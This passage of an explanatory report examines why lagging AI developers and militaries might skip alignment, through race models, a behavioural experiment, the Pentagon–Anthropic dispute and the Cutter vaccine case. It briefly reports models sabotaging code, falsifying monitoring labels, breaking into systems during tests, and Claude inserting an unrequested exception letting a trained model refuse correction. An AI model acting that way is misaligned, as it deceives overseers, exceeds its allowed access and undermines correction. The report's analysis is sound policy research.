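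Every model faced the same scenario, which makes the comparison fair in one respect, but the scenario was contrived and is weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work. The results do suggest that developers first failed because they lacked knowledge, since those with large safety teams failed as badly as those with almost none. Effort seems to have mattered more afterwards. Anthropic had people to look for the cause, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of test. The size of xAI's safety team is a choice, because the company is well funded and could afford more than the two or three staff in Olson's count.

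Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists later case studies in which frontier models from multiple developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels for monitoring other AIs. We can't use these cases to rank the developers or to tell whether the failures came from a lack of skill or a lack of effort. To tell which, someone would have to give a lagging developer a working method and see whether it used the method and whether it succeeded.

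### Are the methods simple and already public?

There is a good case that alignment expertise is less scarce than all this implies. A commenter in a Hacker News thread on *Teaching Claude Why* pointed out that Anthropic had done similar research on open Llama and Qwen models and had released the trained versions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", even though he works at Anthropic and might be expected to stress what is special about its methods. If most developers can already get that far, alignment may not depend on knowledge that only a few of them have.

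AI could also do much of this expert work. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models without human direction. It found fixes for all ten that improved benchmark scores without reducing capability. A lagging developer with access to a similar system might not need a few dozen rare specialists.

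Anthropic also got a better benchmark score by training on test-like scenarios, so somebody still has to judge whether the fix goes deeper and whether the AI did what it was told. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude to train a model to accept correction from humans. Claude added an exception he hadn't asked for, which allowed the model to decline changes it found abhorrent. The training then failed on that point, though it worked for the other beliefs he tried to instil. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that one person can now use these methods and that an inexperienced person could easily miss what went wrong.

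Experts also miss problems, or find ones they can't fix. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models.

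The case for simple, public methods is therefore strongest for faults that someone has already found, explained and built a test for. A laggard with ordinary machine-learning engineers could probably fix many of those if it wanted to. It would find a fault that first appeared in its own model much harder to fix, and without experienced auditors it might never notice it.

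## Why would a company that is behind skip alignment?

A company that can align its systems may still choose not to, even if its managers fear a catastrophe, because skipping the work might be its only way to overtake a rival. Researchers have studied this temptation mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They have now also run a behavioural experiment.

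### How much safety can the leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

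A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve dislike. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that losing may be tolerable because coming first brings little extra advantage.

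Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

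The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.4 and still win, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Winning would then be worth 0.2, the same as staying behind (0.5 × 0.4). If the leader chose safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with just under 0.4, and would prefer that to the 0.3 it would get from losing. The more cautious leader would lose the race, and a disaster would be no less likely.

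This assumes that the runner-up also fears a disaster. If it dismissed the danger and cut its safety to zero, the leader would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

### More teams and more information

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, the best of n teams leads the second best by μ/(n + 1) on average. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

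Knowledge also tends to increase the danger, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, can't tell whether cutting safety would make the difference. When capabilities are public, teams that are nearly level know it. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
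|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely beats many others. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

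The finding about information may not carry over to real companies, which can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) notes that in earlier models of this kind, each firm decides only once. In a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms choose their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy may calm a race in which firms can't react to one another, but it also makes a rival's promise to slow down hard to trust.

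A bigger problem is that *Racing to the Precipice* treats the losers as harmless. Only the winner's safety counts, so a lead of 0.5 at enmity of 0.5 removes all the danger. If laggards keep building, that lead makes only the leader's system safe. If both teams in the earlier example finished, with safety of 0.4 and 0.2, and their failures were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%, instead of 40%. The 8% is only an illustration, because teams might choose different safety levels if they knew that losers could also cause a disaster. The original model explains why a company that is behind puts pressure on the leader, but it leaves out what happens when that company finishes its own system.

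### A race with many rounds

A company that loses one race can usually go on selling products and enter the next. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which companies earn income along the way and the winner gets a large prize at the end. Safe companies pay a cost each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe companies avoid the cost and move faster, for example at speed 1.5, but risk a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. Some companies always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. Over time, companies imitate whichever strategy earns more.

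The outcome depends on how soon the race ends. In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income. Two companies that make the same choice split the prize, but they reach it 1.5 times as fast if both are unsafe. If an unsafe company suffers a setback with probability p, both would do better to play safe when 1.5 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which happens when p is above about 33%.

Unsafe play can spread at much higher risks than that. Suppose a company is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival. If it plays safe, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, an average of a quarter. If it plays unsafe, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, an average of three quarters, and gets it 1.5 times as fast. That is 4.5 times as much, so unsafe play spreads unless the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/4.5, or 78%.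 Between 33% and 78%, all the companies would be better off playing safe, yet they end up playing unsafe. If unsafe play is s times as fast as safe play, the two limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

In the model by Han and colleagues, an unsafe company can also be found out in any round and lose that round's income, for instance because customers refuse its product. This hardly matters in a short race, since the company can still win the prize, but income matters more in a very long one. With their numbers, an unsafe company that isn't found out earns 2.4 per round against a safe rival, while a safe company earns 1 against the same rival. Leaving setbacks aside, the unsafe company earns less on average once the chance of exposure is above about 58%. The threat of exposure should therefore restrain a company that expects decades of competition much more than one that expects the decisive system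 next year.

With more competitors, companies get trapped across a wider range of risks, because a single unsafe company can beat all the safe ones. It also matters who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, found much less unsafe behavior when a few companies compete with many others and most compete with only a few. That pattern may be closer to the real industry than one in which every company has the same number of competitors.

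These models measure the outcome by what the companies earn. If a setback also harmed people outside the race, safe play would be better for society even at risks well below 33%. But Han and colleagues find that companies in long races can be too cautious when the risk is small, so skipping a precaution doesn't always harm society.

### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They recruited participants online and paired them, and each player ran a company. In every round, a safe move took the company 1 step forward, while an unsafe move took it 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 units, worth £2.

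Only the winner risked losing everything earned in the game, and each unsafe move raised that risk. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For one who had played unsafe in half the rounds, it was half that.

The main analysis covers 338 participants. The researchers had preregistered two predictions, that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how they played. Both predictions failed, though risk did have a small effect. Players made unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in a group with a 10% maximum risk, which the researchers added later. That difference was statistically significant.

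The game's rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move turns a tie into a win. That move greatly raises a player's expected earnings in both groups, from 59 units to about 103 where the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 99 where it is 90%.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the following results are more tentative. The odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high just after their rival had made one, depending on the statistical model. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In one of the two most detailed models, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third when both players had just played safe (p = 0.048). In the other, which left out players' first-round choices, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant (p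 = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimates suggested that being further behind lowered the odds of another.

The rules of the game could also explain the unsafe moves, apart from any fear of losing. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could make unsafe moves and collect the extra money at no risk. A real company that is behind doesn't have that protection, because a misaligned system can harm its developer even if the developer never catches up.

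### What can a game show about companies?

A game like this can show how people respond to a rival when everyone has the same rules and rewards, which is almost impossible to observe in real companies. The experiment makes it more believable that one developer's shortcut encourages the next. But every participant had a rival, so it can't show how much competition itself contributed to unsafe play. It also can't show how often a company would skip alignment.

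Participants played alone for about 20 minutes in total and risked only their own small earnings. Companies might be more careful because they have boards, lawyers and reputations, or less careful because they have investors and staff whose wealth depends on winning. The experiment also left out harm to others, while an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company.

The pattern also depends on the player. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and found no common strategy. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to a rival's moves and to their own position. Some could recall the rules but tracked the state of the game poorly, so the study is weak evidence about how AI systems would behave as strategists. But it does suggest that the payoffs alone don't determine how a player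 reacts to falling behind.

### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Companies must also divide money, chips and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

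When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose that whichever company wins the race to AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every company $100 billion. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains $50 billion. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −$10 billion, so a company with no rivals would stop. But if a rival wins, the company faces the same 40% risk with no prize and expects to lose $40 billion, so it would rather win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument that when failure would hurt every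 competitor equally, the danger doesn't affect each one's decision to race.

This reasoning is weaker if the company could make a catastrophe less likely by staying out. In the example, the risk is 40% whoever wins. But if the company were much more careless than its rival, winning would increase the danger to everyone, including itself, and it might do better to stay behind. A company that wrongly believed it was as careful as everyone else would not realize this.

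Economists disagree about the effect of extra competitors. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that going from one competitor to two creates the danger, and that adding more reduces recklessness. All the players end up equally reckless, and the most reckless one determines how far they can go. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect of giving each firm more resources depends on how many firms there are. When there are few, extra resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms can invest more in safety as well as speed. When there are many, extra resources increase the risk. Subsidised computing for laggards could therefore make catastrophe more likely when many firms are competing.

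### Commercial reasons to align, and where they stop

Companies also lose money when their products misbehave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that customers can judge the everyday reliability of AI products fairly well, because published benchmarks measure how often models invent facts and reviewers report on the quality of the code that models write. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), major technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors. Insurers could also reward safety by charging lower premiums for products whose safety practices they can check.

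Competition can increase spending on preventing ordinary AI errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots, that use the same supplier's language model. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations loses money, and its competitors gain. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's combined profit. The supplier, which is in the same position as a frontier developer, may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of a safer model. The analysis explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

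Commercial pressure is most effective at making companies fix faults that customers encounter often and can trace to the company responsible, and many alignment problems are not like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace.

Reputation is also a weak incentive to take care because customers often judge the industry as a whole. A company that is behind can benefit from trust that more careful companies have earned, and a disaster at that company would damage the reputation of them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes this as free-riding, which leads companies to take too little care.

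Legal liability could make developers pay for more of the harm they cause. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) calculates how much a company without competitors should pay. Suppose a release earns its developer $1 billion and gives customers benefits worth $2 billion more than they paid. The developer captures a third of the total benefit, so its decision matches society's interest if it also pays for a third of the harm. For a catastrophe costing $900 billion, that would be $300 billion, which few companies could pay. A company that is behind and close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, and nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

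Choi and colleagues find that a strong first-mover advantage can make two competitors both release too early, even when they would make more profit in total by waiting. A company may instead wait to see from its rival's release whether the technology is safe, which gives a company that is behind a selfish reason to be patient. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which might be impossible with a highly capable misaligned system.

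A laggard also learns little by waiting if the leader has aligned its system and the laggard has not. A year without accidents at the leader is then almost no evidence that the laggard's system is safe. The laggard might still take it as proof that the technology is safe, and release its unaligned system.

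## Why would governments and militaries accept poorly aligned AI?

A government can also decide that alignment isn't worth the wait. Governments buy AI from frontier developers and set terms for its use, and some may eventually build frontier systems themselves. Governments have a reason to hurry that companies lack, because a military that falls behind could lose a war.

### The January 2026 memo

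On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth sent the memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026) to the leaders of the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Several of his orders put this into practice. The Department must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and officials must treat this as a primary criterion when they buy models. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't written into law. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must let the military put a model to "any lawful use", regardless of the supplier's usage policy.

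Hegseth also wants to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. This could mean running the same tests faster rather than skipping them, but the Department's incentives favour speed. Leaders of the priority projects report on deployment speed every month, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "objectivity", by which he means truthful answers without ideological tuning, but he set no comparable standard for how often a system may do something its users didn't intend.

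He never defines alignment and may not mean what AI researchers mean by it. Elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" for agreement between policies, so he may mean that offices shouldn't wait until all their plans match. Even if he means AI systems, he may be thinking of small faults rather than a loss of control.

The trade-off is more reasonable for some uses than for others. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the military's main platform for generative AI, had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 the previous December. Some do routine office work, where a person can correct a bad draft in a minute. Others use the platform for military planning and combat operations. One of Hegseth's priority projects would use AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to attacking a target, where some mistakes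 can't be undone. The 30-day rule is the same for all these uses.

In August 2026 the Department of the Navy adopted the same trade-off in its strategy and, according to The Decoder, applied it to AI systems. The Navy's key metric is the time between collecting new data and producing a military response. It wants language models and AI agents to run on warships and with Marine units, even when an enemy has jammed communications. During jamming, nobody ashore could monitor the agents or shut them down, so the crew would have to notice any misbehaviour themselves. Many of the Navy's planned measures are due by the end of December 2026, but it doesn't plan to finish doubling its number of qualified data and AI engineers until September 2029.

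### A supplier that set limits

The Department's dispute with Anthropic tested how a state treats a developer that sets limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Department told Anthropic that autumn to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

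Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might instead treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use.

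Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. On 3 March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has similar red lines but relies on contractual and technical safeguards instead of firm policy demands. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on particular military operations, according to a partial transcript that Techdirt quotes from CNBC.

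Two courts have since reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The law in her case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios expected the government to appeal.

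On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations. The majority did not think the law required bad intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive subversion.

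On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a security risk stands unless the full court rules otherwise.

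### What the dispute says about alignment

Anthropic and the government were arguing about permitted uses, not about whether Claude was aligned. A government could use a perfectly aligned model for mass surveillance. Anthropic's two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Alignment did come up in two ways, however. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A government lawyer told the appeals judges that the software might contain "red line" restrictions the military didn't know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The military would consider such a model misaligned, because it would follow its developer's wishes over its user's. The usual definition of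 alignment doesn't settle what should happen when developers and users disagree.

There is a serious case for the military's position. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system creates uncertainty in military operations. Students made a similar argument in a Harvard debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. No maker of rifles or artillery has a veto over how soldiers use them, and elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters.

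But a warning that a model isn't ready for a particular use is also a limit on use. Anthropic gave such a warning about autonomous weapons, and it says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation. Other suppliers with doubts about their models now have a reason to keep quiet. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Henderson's dissent, in which she warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Department's demands or risk the same label.

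But the government kept dealing with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language. By about April, according to news reports cited by the district court, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The government evidently wanted the capability enough to keep working with a company it had called a security risk.

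### Fear of a rival

Companies in the race models cut safety to win a prize, but a state may cut it just to avoid falling behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies this kind of modelling to states competing over risky technologies.

Suspicion that a rival is rushing an AI system into service can be enough to make a state rush too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that rushing carries a 10% chance of an accident that does 50 units of damage, and that another year of testing cuts the chance to 2%. The expected loss is then 5 units from rushing and 1 from waiting. But a state that waits while its rival rushes loses another 20 units because its forces are outmatched. If q is the chance that the rival is rushing, the expected loss from waiting is 1 + 20q, which is more than 5 whenever q is above 20%. Two states that would both prefer to wait could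 therefore both rush, and each would expect to lose 5 units instead of 1.

The result depends heavily on what each state believes about the other, and those beliefs may be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American official who assumed otherwise would see a much stronger case for moving quickly.

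Rushing can still be the right choice. In the Harvard debate, one team argued that technological inferiority was the greatest danger and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later. In the example, rushing is right if the rival really is rushing and the accident would do limited harm. If the accident did 500 units of harm instead of 50, the state would lose 50 units on average by rushing and at most 30 by waiting, so it should wait whatever its rival did. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence is closer to the case with the more harmful accident, because a country could win the race and then lose control of its system.

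### Secrecy and the lack of outside checks

Military secrecy hides an AI's failures from the people best able to recognise them. Anthropic can't see the prompts that the Department gives Claude. The district court's order describes a safeguard in Claude Gov, the version for national security users, that scores prompts for risk. Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the safeguard can't intervene. There are good reasons to keep military plans from a supplier, but if Claude misbehaved in a classified operation, the engineers who trained it might never find out and would probably build the next version without correcting the fault.

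Outsiders have even less information. Journalists and academic researchers found many of the faults in commercial chatbots by using them, which they can't do with a model on a classified network. A military could also have legitimate reasons not to report a failure to its allies, since an enemy might learn from the report where to attack.

The commercial and legal pressures that restrain companies are also weaker here. Soldiers can't switch to another army's software. American law generally shields the federal government from claims over combat, and a foreign civilian injured by a faulty targeting system has little chance of winning damages. The Department can choose among suppliers, but at the February meeting Hegseth used this freedom to press for fewer restrictions.

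Courts also hesitate to intervene during a war. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. Lin's ruling shows that judges sometimes examine security claims closely. But she was reviewing the treatment of a company, and nobody has an obvious right to sue because the military tested a model too little.

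### Thirty days to test a model

Before the Department deploys a new version of Claude, it and cloud providers run security tests and compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and of people. Under Hegseth's rule, this testing has to fit into the 30 days after a model's public release, unless the supplier shares the model earlier. Anthropic trains a replacement instead of patching the old model, so each update can introduce new faults and has to be tested again.

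In July 2026, government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani. The lawyers gave this as a reason to exclude a supplier they distrusted, but the same difficulty applies equally to suppliers they trust, because an honest developer can train a misaligned model without knowing it.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, foresaw much of this in *Technology Roulette* (2018). He argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because militaries adopt complex and opaque technologies under competitive pressure and will sometimes lose control of them through accidents, unexpected interactions or sabotage. The threat of retaliation can deter attacks but not accidents. He also warned that one country's accident with AI or an engineered pathogen could harm others,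 so neither the United States nor China could protect itself from the other's mistakes by having better technology.

Danzig also doubted that keeping a human in the loop would solve the problem. For example, one of the Navy's AI programs reportedly cut a submarine planning task from 160 hours to ten minutes. An officer who approves such a plan can check it for obvious errors, but can't redo 160 hours of work without giving up the time saved, and so has to take most of it on trust.

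### China

The Chinese military is also adopting AI quickly. According to The Decoder, researchers at Georgetown University analysed thousands of its public procurement requests, which covered unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, deepfakes for disinformation, and finding targets on land, at sea and in space. The most sensitive projects are presumably missing. A procurement request shows what a military wants, but not whether the product works, how anyone will test it or whether soldiers will use it. The requests are therefore good evidence of China's ambition, but little evidence of how much misalignment its commanders would tolerate.

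Official Chinese statements express more concern about losing control of AI than Hegseth's memo does. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned of signs that frontier models were already slipping out of human control, and of an intelligence explosion that might threaten humanity's survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that no Chinese outlet of such authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

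Such an essay can show that an idea has become respectable in the Party, but it doesn't bind the military. It may also be meant, for example, to present China as the responsible power or to encourage the United States to slow down. American officials have likewise spoken of human control while pressing for speed, so it would be inconsistent to believe one government's statements and dismiss the other's.

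The United States and China have begun to talk about the problem. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for AI to remain "always under human control".

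The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders had agreed on human involvement in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks. Without a written agreement, neither side can say what counts as involvement, and an officer who approves a ten-minute plan might qualify. The incident channel could be more useful in the near term if each side used it to report accidents it would otherwise hide. A state that learns its rival is also having trouble has less reason to fear falling behind.

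### Don't militaries need weapons that obey?

Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that follow orders. A drone that attacks its own side can kill soldiers and end careers, and no general wants an AI agent that ignores an order to stop. Armies also have long experience of controlling dangerous equipment, although the safety records of state operators are mixed. On this view, militaries should be among the most demanding customers for alignment, even though one sentence in a memo by Hegseth may suggest otherwise.

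The Anthropic case somewhat supports this argument. The Department cared enough about obedience to exclude a leading model because it might stop working in the middle of an operation. Before that, the Department had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a top-secret facility clearance.

The Department's next step fits the argument less well. If unpredictable models had been its main worry, it should have demanded better evidence of alignment from every supplier, since its lawyers conceded that other models were just as opaque. Instead, it singled out one company, based essentially on trust. Trusting a supplier's intentions may be a sensible reason to prefer its opaque model, but that trust doesn't protect against goals the supplier never meant to give the model.

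Failures are also easier to notice in some systems than in others. A missile that turns around has obviously failed, but an AI agent that writes code, plans supplies or recommends targets could follow orders for months and still be misaligned. A commander who has only seen the agent obey may conclude that it is aligned, especially when the Department rewards rapid deployment.

The problem could grow if militaries get their own models. The Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder. Outside researchers couldn't test those versions, and findings about the public model might not apply to them. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The government would then direct AI development as well as buy AI, and the same officials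 might decide both how fast to proceed and how much testing was enough.

Militaries have more reason to insist on control over nuclear weapons than over any others, because an unintended launch would do the most harm. Several governments have given assurances that humans will keep control of launch decisions. Yet Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating these decisions, and think that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. Such a state might accept some risk that its own system would launch by mistake if it feared that an enemy would otherwise destroy its forces before anyone could give an order.

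## What happened in other industries when some operators were less careful?

Game theory and government memos can explain why a developer might skip alignment, but little about who gets hurt afterwards. Vaccine makers, nuclear operators, airlines and car companies have longer records. In each industry, some operators took, or appeared to take, less care than others with much the same technology.

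### A polio vaccine that caused polio

On 12 April 1955, the US government licensed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. To make it, companies grew live poliovirus and killed it with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, children in California and Idaho were falling ill with polio after receiving vaccine from one company, Cutter Laboratories. Some of Cutter's vaccine contained live virus.

Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, in *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, counted 204 polio cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, including 158 with paralysis, and 11 deaths. Of these people, 79 had received the vaccine, 105 were family contacts and 20 caught the disease in the wider community, so about 61% of the known victims had never been given the vaccine. Offit (2005), in *Companies, Courts, and the Cutter Case*, reports 200 people permanently paralysed and 10 killed, as well as 70,000 mild cases.

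According to the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), about 17 in every 100,000 people who received Cutter's vaccine developed polio within a month, compared with fewer than 1 in 100,000 who received vaccine from the other four companies combined.

Yet Cutter seems to have lacked knowledge more than the will to be careful. Offit points out that all five companies had trouble killing the virus completely. Salk only later realised that cell debris could shield the virus from the formaldehyde. In a review of Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, Treanor (2006) notes that Cutter followed the available guidelines and sold only batches that had passed the recommended tests. A jury found that the company had not been negligent.

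Polio vaccine manufacturers sent regulators records only of the batches they wanted to sell. A company that kept throwing away batches with live virus in them didn't have to report it, so regulators missed the warning. Cutter's competitors may also have been lucky. One batch from Wyeth Laboratories also came under suspicion, although tests found no live virus in it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) attributes 37 cases to Wyeth and says that the report on them stayed confidential.

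Cutter's failure hurt all the manufacturers. On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending the whole vaccination programme, and the government then released new batches only under stricter rules. TIME reported that by about the end of August, 6.5 million children had received the vaccine instead of the planned 20 million.

The delay may have caused more paralysis than the bad vaccine did. In upstate New York that year, Langmuir and colleagues found 4 paralytic cases per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. If the same difference applied to the 13.5 million children who missed vaccination, vaccinating them in time would have prevented about 2,300 paralytic cases. That estimate is probably too high, because vaccine was scarce anyway and some of these children would have received it too late in the season.

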